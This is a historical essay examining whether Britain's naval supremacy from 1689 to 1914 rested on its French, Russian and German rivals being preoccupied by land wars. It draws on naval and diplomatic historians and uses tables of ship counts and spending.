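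In *Great Britain's 'Blue-Water' Policy, 1689-1815*, Daniel Baugh (1988), an American historian of the Royal Navy, describes the policy as a distinctive system of national security in which the fleet came first. Economic historians who draw on his article rank preventing invasion as the navy's absolute priority, and supporting allies, protecting trade and attacking enemy commerce as secondary tasks. A continental ally was useful in such a system, but the fleet had to keep Britain safe even without one.

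In *Parliament, Naval Spending and the Public*, Baugh also compares how England and France paid for the wars of 1689–1713. He finds that England relied on long-term loans and kept control of its short-term debts, most of which were the navy's. In France, short-term government paper multiplied during the second of those wars. This difference in borrowing is a reason for British naval strength that has nothing to do with allies, although fighting large armies on land would also have strained French credit.

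N.A.M. Rodger puts even more weight on conditions within Britain. Linda Colley, reviewing *The Command of the Ocean* in the London Review of Books, says he shows that British command of the oceans owed more to changes on land than at sea. She is referring to changes within Britain, not to wars on the continent. Rodger has written elsewhere that British sea power had broader and deeper public support than that of any other naval country. If sea power rested on that support, an ally in Germany could make the navy's task easier but could not replace a strong fleet.

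The American war does not settle the dispute. Britain had no major ally on the continent and lost command of American waters at the crucial moment, as one would expect from Simms's argument, but it had also mobilised late. By contrast, when Spain attacked in 1762, the British navy was already at full strength, and Britain defeated France and Spain together. That victory does not show that the fleet was enough on its own, because France was still fighting in Germany. Britain never fought the Bourbon powers in that century with a fully prepared fleet while France had no land war to occupy it.

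### Money or skill?

The budget argument also assumes that money largely decided the contest at sea. If the British won because they sailed and fought better, extra money for France would have changed less. Patrick O'Brien, an economic historian, and Xavier Duran examined this question for the years 1653 to 1805. They borrowed a distinction from economics:

**what a navy achieves = efficiency × what its ships, men and supplies would ordinarily achieve**

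Efficiency here means anything that gets more from the same resources, such as better tactics, bolder officers or superior ship design. No one can calculate it from the data, so O'Brien and Duran (2010), in *Total Factor Productivity for the Royal Navy from Victory at Texal (1653)*, examine the reasons naval historians usually give for British superiority and ask whether any of them had a large effect.

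O'Brien and Duran first consider ships and guns, and find no sustained British technological lead in either. Shipbuilding designs and craftsmen crossed borders, and British officers often envied French and Spanish ships. Copper sheathing for hulls and investment in dry docks gave Britain temporary advantages, and some of its guns may have been better after 1776.

Ordinary sailors had little incentive to work harder than their rivals. The navy kept seamen's real pay at its 1652 level until the mutinies of 1797, and impressed most of them into service. Prize money went mainly to the officers, and the men who fought at Trafalgar took home about £10 each. British naval administration also does not look clearly less corrupt than the French or Spanish. O'Brien and Duran conclude that the margin of efficiency was probably small, and that Britain won mainly by spending more, for longer, on a larger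 fleet.

They describe this as provisional. They relied largely on English secondary sources, and for French spending they had only unquantified indications that the army received far more than the navy between 1714 and 1800. Poor incentives also don't prove that a navy performed poorly. British crews spent far longer at sea than crews shut in port by a blockade, and practice may have mattered more than pay. Rodger puts much more weight on efficiency, and the failures of 1779 suggest that the difference between the fleets could sometimes be large.

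Britain's wealth and its naval skill were also connected. Its merchant fleet grew from an estimated 340,000 tons in 1686 to 1.2 million in 1790, and the navy drew trained sailors from it in wartime. The navy in turn protected the trade that employed them. France could not create such a pool of sailors within a few years, so when it spent more on its navy, it could add ships faster than trained crews.

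If O'Brien and Duran are right that resources decided the contest, anything that took money from the French fleet helped Britain. But they trace Britain's resources chiefly to its taxes and loans, which would have given it a strong navy even if France had had no enemies on land. Their argument therefore supports the link between money and sea power more strongly than it supports the claim that Britain depended on French land wars.

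### Why the comparison does not settle the later century

The two wars show that France could spend much more on ships when it was not fighting on land, and that the balance at sea could shift soon afterwards. This is good evidence that land wars held back the French navy, but it is harder to apply to the years after 1815, when France was mostly at peace. The Seven Years' War shows how a land campaign affected the navy, and the effect of a peacetime army may have been different.

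The American war is closer to the situation after 1815, and it suggests that land commitments had a weaker effect on naval strength. France was spending an average of 106 million livres a year on a large army that had little to do in Europe. But its government wanted a bigger navy and could borrow, so it still built a fleet that could challenge Britain with Spanish help.

Chaline puts French debt payments soon after the war at 165 million livres a year, almost half the state's prewar annual income. France still launched around 200,000 tons of new warships in the 1780s, more than Britain, before revolution and a new continental war interrupted the naval race. It could match Britain's fleet for a time, but the monarchy could not pay for this indefinitely, even without an enemy on land.

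After 1815 Spain no longer had a large fleet to lend France, and Britain's wartime alliances, in which its money and troops had helped keep French armies busy, had ended. British industry had also moved far ahead. Jonathan Boff, reviewing Rodger's *The Price of Victory*, a later volume of the same naval history, says British success in this period came mainly from a lack of competition. He says the first economic challengers able to sustain a military threat emerged with the unification of Germany and the reunification of the United States after its civil war. On his account, Britain's nineteenth-century rivals lacked the economic strength for a long naval race, regardless of what they spent on their armies. In 1778 France was strong enough to upset the balance at sea by changing its priorities, but the same change might have had less effect against the industrial Britain of 1850.

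## Did France and Russia build fleets when the continent was quiet, and stop when it was not?

France only sometimes followed this pattern. It spent more on its navy in the calm 1820s and mid-1840s, and less after Germany defeated it in 1871. But in 1849 it gave up a large naval programme while revolutions occupied its neighbours, and in the 1880s and 1890s it built warships to use against Britain although Germany had the strongest army in Europe. Russia had little to fear on land for most of the years from 1815 to 1854, yet it never tried to match the British fleet.

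### Counting ships over a century

The standard datasets do not fit together well enough to give one series for the whole century. Glete's book *Navies and Nations* stops at 1860. Thompson and George Modelski counted only the largest warships, and only those of the great powers. *Power at Sea*, by Crisher and Souva, starts in 1865 and adds up the tonnage of each country's active warships above a minimum size, but gives no spending figures. Correlates of War, an academic project that collects data on states and conflicts, combines each state's army and navy spending into one figure.

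The rules for including ships can also make a fleet appear to change when it didn't. Crisher and Souva count every ship of at least 1,000 tons until 1879, but from 1880 they count only ships of at least 2,000 tons with a gun of five inches or more. A navy with many small vessels on colonial stations therefore loses tonnage in their data in 1880, even if it kept every ship. *Power at sea 2.0* (2026) extends their series to 2025 and adds twenty variables, but it still has no data for the first half century after Waterloo.

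Shipscribe's *Introduction*, a history of the French navy from 1816 to 1859, has the fullest French figures for the years before 1860. The table shows them alongside the main wars and crises on land.

| Decade | Wars and crises on land | French naval money | French ships of the line afloat | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–19 | Allied troops occupy part of France until 1818 | State bankrupt, fleet decaying | 56 (1818) | 12 |
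| 1820s | France invades Spain (1823); Russia fights Turkey (1828–29) | Regular budget rises from 50 million francs (1820) to 65 million (1830) | 33 (1829) | 20 |
| 1830s | Revolutions in France, Belgium and Poland (1830) | Regular budget back at 65 million only in 1838 | 21 (1839) | 25 |
| 1840s | War scare (1840); revolutions across Europe (1848–49) | 93 million extra over seven years, planned in 1846, stopped after 1849 | 26 (1849) | 23 |
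| 1850s | Crimean War (1854–56); France fights Austria (1859) | 235 million over 14 years from 1858 | 42 (1859) | 5 |

Armoured ships then made wooden battleships obsolete, so a count for the 1860s would measure something different.

### The quiet decades after Waterloo

The French navy of 1815 could not have challenged Britain even if the army had cost nothing. In April 1814 it had 104 ships of the line afloat or under construction. By August it had 73, mainly because France surrendered the ships in ports and yards outside its new borders. By late 1819 it had 58, since most of the rest were too rotten to be worth repairing. In 1817 the navy estimated that at this rate the fleet would disappear within ten years. The government also owed the victors an indemnity of 700 million francs.

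Baron Portal, the navy minister from 1818 to 1821, drew up a recovery plan called the Programme of 1820. Its final version called for 40 ships of the line and 50 frigates. He thought France could have this fleet in ten years for 65 million francs a year. The indemnity alone would have covered that annual spending for more than ten years.

Portal wanted a battle fleet that would keep France ahead of every other navy and could form the core of a coalition against Britain, which he did not expect France to fight alone. The frigates were meant to exploit Britain's difficulty in defending trade and colonies all over the world. The plan therefore depended on finding naval allies as well as money.

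The French navy's regular budget rose slowly during the 1820s, as expected in a calm decade if land commitments limited naval spending. The number of ships in use doubled, from 103 in 1820 to 206 in 1828. Some of them supported the army. More than 90 ships took part in the invasion of Spain in 1823, and the force that took Algiers in 1830 included 11 ships of the line and 25 frigates. If the army and navy compete for money, a land campaign leaves less for the fleet, but these campaigns gave the fleet more work. Most of the extra ships were frigates or smaller, though, and the number of ships of the line afloat kept falling.

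The revolution of July 1830 ended the growth. Supporters of the new king, Louis Philippe, blamed high government spending for economic distress and disorder and made the navy cut its request for 1831 to 60.5 million francs. The special funds that had paid for the operations of the 1820s fell more sharply and did not recover until 1840.

France was also in some danger on land in 1830. When Belgium rebelled against its Dutch king that year, Russia wanted to intervene and kept mobilising troops until late November, according to *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe* (Rendall 2006), a study of four crises between 1814 and 1840. That danger could explain the naval cut of 1831, but the savings continued for years after the danger had passed, so the domestic explanation is better.

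The explanation that Britain's rivals were occupied on land fits Russia worse than it fits France. In an internal memorandum, probably from 1831, Tsar Nicholas I wrote of his country that "she has nothing to fear; her frontiers are sufficient for her". In 1838 a prominent official told the crown prince that Russia now had friendly neighbours. Rendall calls Russia the strongest power in continental Europe for several decades after 1815. If land threats held back rival fleets, Russia should have been the first to build one.

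Russia kept a considerable navy but did not try to overtake the Royal Navy. *Past and Present State of the Russian Navy*, an article of 1840, rated the Russian fleet less formidable than the American one but ranked it next in importance because of its peacetime size and its closeness to Britain.

The Russian army crushed a revolt in Poland, fought Turkey and was conquering the Caucasus. These wars could support the view that Britain's rivals were too busy on land to challenge it at sea, but none of these opponents was a great power threatening Russia. Russia chose some of the wars, which makes those temptations rather than threats in Mahan's terms. Russia was also poor, and if poverty was the real obstacle to a larger fleet, a safer frontier would have made little difference.

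The version of the argument based on an evenly matched Europe fits these decades better. It predicts small rival fleets during a long calm, and the French and Russian fleets both stayed well behind Britain's. But historians disagree about whether Europe was evenly matched.

### Schroeder's case against distraction

The American historian Paul Schroeder argues in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914* that Britain and Russia were stronger and far less vulnerable than France, Austria and Prussia. In his view, when the two worked together, as they did at the most important moments between 1815 and 1848, they decided the outcome, and the other three could not have balanced them.

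He calls this arrangement a dual hegemony, British in western Europe and Russian in the east. The weaker powers could accept it because Britain and Russia seldom used their dominance openly and left smaller spheres of influence to others. Nenashi (2016), in *Paul W. Schroeder's International History*, calls the same idea "shared hegemony".

Schroeder treats rules as being as important as power. The settlement of 1815 satisfied the victors' main demands without humiliating France, and its treaties gave every government something to lose. It also joined the German states in a defensive league under Austria and Prussia and made Switzerland neutral. Quarrels in central Europe had repeatedly drawn outside powers into war in the eighteenth century.

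The great powers then handled disputes together, often at conferences, a practice known as the Concert of Europe. If one government went too far, the others usually acted as a group to hold it to the treaties rather than arming against it. Schroeder calls this "grouping". Governments still competed for influence and leadership, but they no longer tried to destroy each other or take large territories.

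If Schroeder is right, land threats did not distract France and Russia before 1854. French governments had no powerful enemy about to cross the Rhine, and most of them accepted the settlement because it made them safer. Russia had the most freedom to build a fleet, and it often cooperated with Britain. British supremacy at sea would then have rested partly on an understanding with Russia, the strongest land power, which the distraction argument treats as a rival too busy to compete.

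Schroeder's account of Latin America shows how this could work at sea. Spain's and Portugal's colonies won their independence, and no foreign power intervened to stop them. The British navy helped to deter intervention, but he thinks the main reason was that the continental monarchies, though they sympathized with Spain, never seriously tried to send an expedition. British naval superiority therefore looked decisive partly because nobody tested it.

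Schroeder (1986), in *The 19th-Century International System*, also rejects the idea that Europe was simply tired of war. He points out that earlier wars had been almost as costly, allowing for the size of the countries involved, and that statesmen had also wanted a durable peace after 1648, 1713, 1763 and 1783 without achieving one as stable as that of 1815. This is a good argument against exhaustion as the cause of a long peace, but exhaustion could still have mattered for navies, because a bankrupt French government might have been unable to pay for ships.

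Other historians still describe the Vienna system as a balance of power. In a reply to Schroeder's 1992 article *Did the Vienna Settlement Rest on a Balance of Power?* (reprinted in Schroeder 2004), Gruner (1992) calls it a reformed balance with several centres and built-in checks. He denies that its makers designed it for the dominance of one or two states, and thinks its driving forces were far more complex than Schroeder allows.

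Rendall takes a middle position. He agrees that Russia held back when it could have taken more. In 1829 its army approached Constantinople, and its leaders did not expect Britain or France to resist at once, but Nicholas made peace and left the sultan on his throne.

But the foreign minister, Nesselrode, also feared that destroying the Ottoman Empire would eventually unite the other powers against Russia and start a general war. Four years later he warned again that acting against the sultan's wishes would unite them all. Rendall concludes that the balance of power did much to restrain Russia, Prussia and especially France, and that all three also restrained themselves.

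There is also reason to doubt that Britain was one of two hegemons, at least at the beginning. Rodger (2024) says in *The Price of Victory* that little of the popular picture of Britain as an industrial and imperial superpower was true in 1815. Britain had a strong fleet but a small army, which gave it little direct power over events in central Europe.

These disagreements matter more for the evenly matched version than for the busy version. If Gruner and Rendall are right, a balance of power did help keep the continent safe for Britain, though through fear of a hostile coalition. If Schroeder is right, the strongest land power was already far ahead of its neighbours, and British supremacy survived because that power was cautious and too poor to use its position at sea. In neither account do France and Russia go without ships because they had spent the money defending their frontiers.

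Schroeder's explanation is also incomplete. A general commitment to peaceful rules can explain why France did not attack Britain, but it explains less well why Portal planned a fleet for a future coalition against Britain. French governments accepted the settlement but also prepared for it to fail.

### Why France built in the 1840s and stopped in 1848

In 1839 war broke out between the Ottoman sultan and Mehemet Ali of Egypt, whom France supported. In July 1840 Britain formed a coalition with Russia, Austria and Prussia to make Mehemet Ali withdraw. France had nine ships of the line in the eastern Mediterranean against about 14 British ones, and it had no allies. After months of threats it backed down.

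The navy had kept part of its fleet unlaunched on the building slips, which was cheap and prevented the timber from rotting. During the crisis it tried to launch and man 12 frigates from this reserve. It stopped because, even with more money, it could not have found enough sailors until the fishing fleet returned from the Grand Banks off Newfoundland at the end of the year.

France faced danger on land and at sea at once, since three of the four powers in the coalition had large armies. Schroeder thinks French preparations for a war against Austria and Prussia were largely a bluff, so the crisis may have looked more dangerous than it was. Even so, if threats on land drew resources away from rival navies, France should have moved money from the fleet to the army. Instead, the government relaxed the limits on naval spending. The crisis raised total military spending, so France could spend more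 on the army without cutting the fleet.

The French navy now turned to steam, which could make the number of ships matter less. A programme of 1842 called for 40 large fighting steamers. Two years later the Prince de Joinville, a naval officer and a son of the king, published a pamphlet arguing that steamships would let France concentrate its forces at a place it chose, overwhelm the local defence, and raid the coast or land an army. The pamphlet caused a scare in England and led the British to build many new coastal fortifications.

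In 1846 the French navy combined its plans in a single programme of 40 ships of the line and 100 steamers, at an extra cost of 93 million francs, or 13.3 million a year. The continent was at peace and France's frontiers were quiet, which fits the idea that France built ships when it was not occupied on land. But its frontiers had been just as quiet in the mid-1830s, when the naval budget was lower. Since then, Britain had humiliated France, and steam had offered a possible way to challenge British supremacy at sea.

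The revolution of 1848 replaced the monarchy with a republic, and the programme collapsed. The 1847 and 1848 budgets had each included the full instalment, but the 1849 budget included only 2.7 million francs and later budgets included nothing. The navy received less than a third of the 93 million in total. The squadron that France had promised to keep off West Africa to act against the slave trade shrank from 26 ships at the end of 1847 to three at the end of 1851.

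France's naval cuts during the upheavals of 1848–50 are the clearest evidence against the busy version before 1870. Austria was fighting revolts in Hungary and Italy, and Prussia was dealing with a revolution. Schroeder notes that the upheavals led to no war between great powers and moved no international boundary. France had fewer dangerous neighbours than usual, yet it cut its navy more sharply than at any time since 1815. The evenly matched version makes no prediction about such a cut.

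### Revolution, debt and exhaustion

Revolution was therefore a more important cause of low French naval spending than foreign armies were, at least until 1870. The new governments of 1830 and 1848 each came to power in an economic crisis and cut spending. Shipbuilding suffered most because the navy could not easily spend less on crews and operations. Fear of revolution also gave continental rulers a reason to keep large armies, which they used against their own subjects in Poland and Italy.

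A supporter of the distraction argument might count this second effect as distraction on land, though that would change the argument considerably. An army that keeps a dynasty on its throne costs as much as one that guards a frontier, but a treaty with the neighbours would not make it any smaller. Britain's advantage would then have come from having more secure governments than its rivals, rather than from their need to defend land frontiers.

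Debt and exhaustion explain the first few years after Waterloo best. The French navy had rotting ships, little money, and an officer corps divided between Napoleon's men and the many royalists who had returned from exile. By 1830 the regular naval budget had reached Portal's target, so these causes mattered much less. They can hardly explain the halt of 1849, a generation after the war.

### From steam battleships to the first ironclad, 1852–61

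Louis Napoleon took control of France in a coup in December 1851 and became Emperor Napoleon III a year later. Early in 1852 a converted ship of the line, the *Charlemagne*, showed that a large warship could use a steam-driven screw propeller. The French navy estimated that Britain had ten such ships afloat or under construction and France had three. The new government gave the navy much more money for shipbuilding, and the navy decided to convert seven more ships.

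In May 1852 the French navy minister told his advisers that France, in a war with England, should strike hard at British trade while threatening a sudden landing on the British coast. His government formed this plan before the Crimean War made France an ally of Britain. France's position on land had not improved since 1849, but a new regime with greater ambitions had come to power, and its finances were recovering.

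The Programme of 1857 set out to replace the sailing fleet. It planned for 40 steam ships of the line and a transport fleet able to carry 40,000 soldiers. The final version allowed 235 million francs over 14 years from 1858, according to Weapons and Warfare's *An Anglo-French squadron of steamers bombards Odessa*. That is nearly 17 million a year, about a quarter more than the instalments of the 1846 programme. The transports would have been useful for invading England, but also for moving an army to Italy or the Black Sea, so some of the money spent on the navy also strengthened the army.

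The programme let the navy minister replace one type of ship with another, and this soon proved useful. Stanislas Dupuy de Lôme, the engineer who had directed the programme's technical work, designed the *Gloire*, a wooden ship protected by iron plates. She was the first seagoing ironclad, launched in 1859. She made France's planned fleet of 40 new wooden battleships out of date before it could be finished, along with most of the battleships Britain already had. France could now compete without first matching the old British fleet ship for ship.

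The idea that Britain's rivals built fleets when they were not occupied on land partly fits these years. The Crimean War humiliated Russia, weakened it internally and left Austria isolated, so by 1857 France was safer on land. But in 1859 France fought Austria in northern Italy and kept building ironclads. France had chosen that war, which lasted less than three months, so it may have been too short and too cheap to affect the navy much.

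These years fit the evenly matched version better. For a time France was the most influential power on the continent, and it was also building the most serious naval challenge Britain had faced since 1815, as that version would lead us to expect. British supremacy survived because Britain answered with the *Warrior* and then with more armoured ships. British industry could make up for a temporary French lead in design even when France was relatively safe on land.

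### Priorities after the defeat of 1870–71

The years after the Franco-Prussian War are the strongest case for the view that Britain's rivals were too busy on land to compete at sea. France had lost Alsace and part of Lorraine, so it had a new frontier to defend. It also had to pay an indemnity of five billion francs, and German troops stayed in France until 1873. The French government introduced general conscription, built a line of forts in the east and cut the navy's budget.

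The indemnity was more than twenty times the planned cost of the Programme of 1857, so debt alone could explain a smaller fleet, but not why France spent heavily on its army at the same time. When money was short, the government put the army, which faced Germany, ahead of the navy.

The war had also damaged the navy's reputation. The French fleet controlled the North Sea and the Baltic for much of 1870, but this did not save the army, and thousands of sailors ended up defending Paris on land. Ministers could reasonably conclude that more battleships would not help against Germany. Germany's power on land therefore reduced the French fleet both by making the army more expensive and by making a navy look less useful.

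Russia was weak at sea for a different reason. After defeating Russia in the Crimean War, Britain and its allies imposed a peace treaty in 1856 that barred it from keeping a war fleet in the Black Sea. The ban lasted until 1871, and Russia still had no battle fleet there when it fought Turkey in 1877–78. The ban had little to do with Russia's land frontiers.

The argument that Britain was safe because the continental powers were evenly matched does not explain the 1870s so easily. Germany was now the strongest state on the continent, so on that argument it should have been the main danger to Britain. But German governments did not try to build a fleet to rival Britain's for another quarter of a century. A strong position on land did not by itself make a government want to challenge Britain at sea.

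### Fleets against Britain in the 1880s and 1890s

French naval building recovered long before the German threat ended. Kennedy dates the beginning of the end of British naval supremacy to 1884, when Britain began a new programme in response to French investment in ships. According to *Sea Power*, an economic study of naval competition by Koyama, Rahman and Sng (2017), the German and American navies grew after the French recovery.

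France built more ships in the early 1880s, when it was on fairly good terms with Germany and was acquiring Tunisia and parts of Indochina. It could afford them because it had paid off its indemnity to Germany and was rich enough to spend more on both its army and its navy. The timing could be read as evidence that France turned to its navy when it was less occupied on land, but it had not recovered Alsace and Lorraine, and it did not reduce its army.

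The next interruption to French battleship building came from a change in naval strategy. Admiral Aube, navy minister from January 1886 to May 1887, suspended work on battleships because he believed that fast cruisers and cheap torpedo boats could defeat Britain by attacking its trade. He would have wanted this kind of fleet even without a German threat. The slowdown is therefore not evidence that danger on land held back French shipbuilding, although it came shortly before the war scare of April 1887, which began when Germany arrested a French police official near the frontier.

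Russia began to build battleships for the Black Sea in 1883, when an agreement with Germany and Austria made its western frontier safer than usual. This fits the view that British supremacy depended on its rivals being occupied on land. But Russia kept building after 1890, when Germany let their last treaty lapse and Russia became more exposed on land.

France and Russia completed their alliance in 1894. Each could now expect the other to occupy part of the German army, which might have freed money for ships. The alliance also made it easier to imagine their fleets fighting Britain together. But they had allied because they feared Germany and its allies, so they could not disarm on land. Their larger fleets depended more on growing revenues, and on their governments' willingness to spend them, than on smaller armies.

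Britain answered with the Naval Defence Act of 1889, which provided for 70 ships, including 10 battleships and 42 cruisers. Critics had warned that France would respond by building more, and Koyama and colleagues think they were right. They write that the Act and the Spencer programme of 1894, both meant to deter rivals, appear to have spurred them to invest more in their navies. This claim takes up one sentence of a preliminary paper, so it is a suggestion more than a finding, but France did adopt a new building programme within two years of the Act.

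If France and Russia built some of their ships in response to British building, the state of Europe's land frontiers was not the main cause of that building. Koyama and colleagues suggest two other causes, using a model in which two rival states spend on armies and navies to win control of trade by land and by sea. As warships become more powerful and more expensive, the two states' naval spending converges. Growing overseas trade also gives states more to gain from sea power.

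They tested the model on data for 1886 to 1913 from *Brassey's*, an annual survey of the world's navies, and found early support for the idea that growing trade contributed to naval arms races. Trade was growing for all the naval powers in these years, whether or not they had dangerous neighbours. Growing trade could explain why rival fleets grew together, but it does not explain why France, rather than some other trading country, built a fleet aimed at Britain.

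The 1880s and 1890s therefore count against the busy version in its simple form, because France and Russia both built fleets while they feared Germany. These years also fit the evenly matched version poorly. By 1894 two alliances of roughly comparable strength faced each other on the continent, and neither could easily dominate it. Rival fleets grew anyway, although that version implies they should have stayed small. Britain did keep its lead, as the same version predicts, but it had to spend much more to do so.

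How large the lead was depended on the method of counting. A parliamentary return of January 1896, which the journalist G. W. Steevens, in *Naval Policy*, examined that year, gave these figures:

| Navy | Battleships completed | Battleships under construction | All warships larger than torpedo boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 46 | 10 | 384 |
| France | 25 | 9 | 160 |
| Germany | 20 | 3 | 81 |
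| Russia | fewer than Germany | – | 90 |

Britain narrowly passed the two-power test, with 46 completed battleships against 45 for France and Germany combined. It would fail by one ship once all three countries finished the ships they were building, and it already failed by nine if coast-defence ships were counted. Britain had 126 cruisers, only five fewer than the other five European great powers together.

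Steevens thought these comparisons were nearly worthless, because one battleship could be much stronger than another. Ministers were more confident. Arthur Balfour told the Commons that the fleet should be able to fight the two largest fleets that could be brought against it "on satisfactory terms", and that by 1898–99 Britain would have a very considerable superiority over them. He counted only ships that had good guns, armour and speed and carried enough coal to fight far from home, so he left out some of the smaller French and Russian ships.

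Sir John Colomb, a member of Parliament who wrote on naval strategy, objected that equal numbers would not be enough. An enemy fleet could stay in port and choose when to come out, while the British had to keep watch outside. He said that it would take twenty or even thirty battleships to hold ten in certain ports. By his standard, France and Russia could threaten British control of the sea with fewer ships than Britain.

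Another member, Hugh Arnold-Forster, complained that for ten years governments had increased the navy only when agitation forced them to. British spending in these years is therefore an uncertain guide to how dangerous France and Russia were. The critics in the debate still thought mainly of those two countries, and Sir Charles Dilke called the government's plans "a France and Russia programme". Yet Germany already had more battleships than Russia, even before passing either of its navy laws.

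## Could Germany pay for both a great army and a great fleet?

Between 1898 and 1912 Germany paid for both. It kept one of Europe's strongest armies, with France on one side and Russia on the other, and built a battle fleet second only to Britain's. After that, almost all its new defence money went to the army. By then Britain had outbuilt Germany in the newest ships, so Germany was already losing the naval race when the army's needs ended it.

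### The Navy Laws and the "risk fleet"

Germany started building a great fleet because its industry was growing quickly and Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted influence overseas to match Britain's. France and Russia were now allies, and a government that thought only of war on two fronts would have spent the money on soldiers. In June 1897 Wilhelm put Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who held the post until 1916, in charge of the Imperial Naval Office, which planned the fleet and defended its budget.

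He worked through laws in which the Reichstag, the German parliament, approved the fleet as a whole:

| Year | Main provision |
|---|---|
| 1898 | A fleet of 19 battleships |
| 1900 | 38 battleships |
| 1906 | 20 large cruisers instead of 14 |
| 1908 | Four capital ships a year for four years |
| 1912 | 61 capital ships in all |

The laws also fixed the age at which a new ship would replace an old one. From 1908 this was 20 years, so three orders a year would maintain a fleet of 60 capital ships. The Reichstag still voted the navy's money every year, but its members could not easily refuse a replacement already required by law.

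A draft memo of February 1900, printed in German History in Documents and Images' *The "Risk Fleet"*, sets out the Naval Office's reasoning. Its officials ruled out attacking British trade because cruisers needed fortified bases abroad, and Germany could never catch up with Britain in bases. But Britain also had no army to protect it if its home fleet lost a battle. They concluded that Britain would not dare to attack if Germany had a battle fleet able to take on that home fleet. They put the German battle fleet at one third of British strength under the first navy law and two thirds under the second.

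The officials expected Britain to build more ships in reply, but did not think it could expand its fleet as fast as Germany. By 1920 Britain would have to build nearly three times the tonnage of the whole German fleet under the first law just to replace old ships. They also planned to keep two thirds of German tonnage in service, twice the British proportion, and expected Britain to continue to have trouble recruiting sailors.

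Tirpitz also counted on Britain's other enemies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Britain has 60 battleships, Germany has 40, and France and Russia have 50 between them. By Lanchester's rule, Britain would beat Germany but have only about 45 ships left, fewer than France and Russia together. A British government that foresaw this might prefer to make concessions to Germany. Tirpitz therefore hoped to gain from Britain's distraction, much as Britain had supposedly gained from the distraction of France and Russia.

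His calculation failed once Britain had settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. If neither was likely to attack, Britain could risk losing those 15 ships.

Until the German fleet was finished, it was also too weak to deter an attack but large enough to provoke one. German leaders remembered 1807, when the British attacked Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, wrote that Britain had been strongly inclined to make a similar attack in 1904–05, when war carried no risk for it. He was defending his life's work after a lost war, so his account is weak evidence of British intentions.

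Tirpitz may eventually have wanted more than deterrence. Epkenhans (2004), in a study of German warship building and shipyards, finds skilfully hidden hints that he wanted to match Britain's fleet in strength. If so, the two-to-three ratio was only a stage, and Britain had more reason for alarm than the official theory suggested.

### What the army and the fleet cost

In March 1911 Reginald McKenna, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told Parliament how much Britain and Germany had spent on new warships and their weapons. The table shows his figures in millions of pounds (Hansard, 1911).

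| Year | Britain | Germany | German spending as a share of British |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1898–99 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 32% |
| 1899–1900 | 9.3 | 2.8 | 30% |
| 1900–01 | 10.0 | 3.4 | 34% |
| 1901–02 | 10.3 | 4.7 | 45% |
| 1902–03 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 48% |
| 1903–04 | 12.4 | 4.4 | 35% |
| 1904–05 | 13.0 | 4.3 | 33% |
| 1905–06 | 11.4 | 4.7 | 42% |
| 1906–07 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 49% |
| 1907–08 | misprinted | 5.9 | – |
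| 1908–09 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 91% |
| 1909–10 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 92% |
| 1910–11 (probable) | 14.7 | 11.4 | 77% |
| 1911–12 (estimated) | 17.6 | 11.7 | 67% |

Germany at first spent about a third as much as Britain on new ships, but in 1908–10 it spent over nine tenths as much. It had nearly caught up partly because British spending fell by a third between 1904–05 and 1908–09, before doubling in the next three years. The comparison therefore depends on the years chosen. From 1904–05 to 1910–11, German spending rose by 166 percent and British spending by only 14 percent. From 1908–09 to 1911–12, the British increase was twice the German one.

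New ships were only part of the cost. Germany's whole naval budget was £6.7 million in 1899, according to Hansard's *Naval Expenditure of Great Britain*. As Germany began to build dreadnoughts, it reached 259 million marks (about £12.7 million) in 1906 and 419 million marks (about £20.5 million) in 1909. It then grew more slowly, to £23.3 million for 1914–15, according to *Naval Expenditure* (1914) in the Manawatu Herald, a New Zealand newspaper.

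The army remained much more expensive. Skold (2023), in *The Race with No Finish Line*, a study of the Anglo-German naval race, calculates that the navy took 14 percent of German defence spending on average in 1892–98 and 27 percent in 1899–1913. The navy had doubled its share, but nearly three quarters of the money still went to the army. Skold's figures for the two countries look like this:

| | Germany | Britain |
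|---|---|---|
| Defence spending as a share of national product, 1898 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| The same, 1913 | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Navy's average share of defence money | 27% (1899–1913) | 57% (1903–14) |
| Regular army, 1898 | 585,453 | 184,853 |
| Regular army, 1913 | 790,985 | 181,100 |
| National debt as a share of national product, 1898 | 6.8% | 33.6% |
| The same, 1914 | 10.2% | 27.7% |

Britain could hold its army budget almost flat after the Boer War and give the navy nearly all the extra money. German governments could not, and the German army grew by about 200,000 men while the fleet was being built. The German navy needed far fewer men. It had 28,326 in 1900 and 57,374 in 1910, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Strength of the German Army (1890-1914)*, so the two services competed for money much more than for recruits.

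### Who would pay?

The German central government had few taxes of its own. It relied on customs duties, taxes on goods, payments from the member states and loans, while the states kept the income taxes. Taxes on everyday goods fell hardest on workers, which was one reason the Social Democrats opposed the fleet. Taxes on wealth would have fallen on the landowning nobility, who mostly cared more about the army.

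Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow tried to relieve the budget with a tax on inheritances, but the landowners and their allies in the Reichstag defeated it in 1909, and he resigned that July. By then he also doubted the fleet. He expected Germany to need a larger army soon, because Britain had settled its disputes with France and Russia, and he thought that even Germany could not afford both a strong army and a strong navy in the long run. Concern about paying for both had thus led him to the continental distraction argument. Tirpitz admitted that the fleet still had no chance against Britain's, but he had the Kaiser's support and would not slow its construction.

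Borrowing covered part of the gap. By Skold's figures, the central government's debt rose from £113 million in 1898 to £245 million in 1911. This was still small beside Britain's debt, but the German states owed a great deal more, much of it for railways. The central government's debt alone therefore makes Germany look freer to borrow than it was.

The shipyards did not limit the programme in the same way. Epkenhans finds that building slips longer than 200 metres increased from three in 1899 to twenty in 1913, and that employment in private yards grew from 42,000 workers in 1900 to 72,500 in 1913. Tirpitz had encouraged this growth, hoping that foreign customers would buy about a third of what the yards built. Instead, exports fell from 15 percent of German merchant shipbuilding in 1898 to 5 percent in 1905, and German shipowners still bought about a quarter of their ships from cheaper British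 yards.

German shipyards depended on navy orders and pressed the Naval Office to keep placing them. This made the fleet harder to cut, even when its military value was in doubt.

### The army's turn, 1912–13

Germany stepped up its naval building in 1906 and 1908, soon after Japan's defeat of Russia in the war of 1904–05 had made Germany's eastern frontier safer than it had been for years. The timing fits the argument that threats on land held back Britain's naval rivals, although the launch of *Dreadnought* and German anger over a crisis in Morocco also helped persuade the Reichstag to fund the ships.

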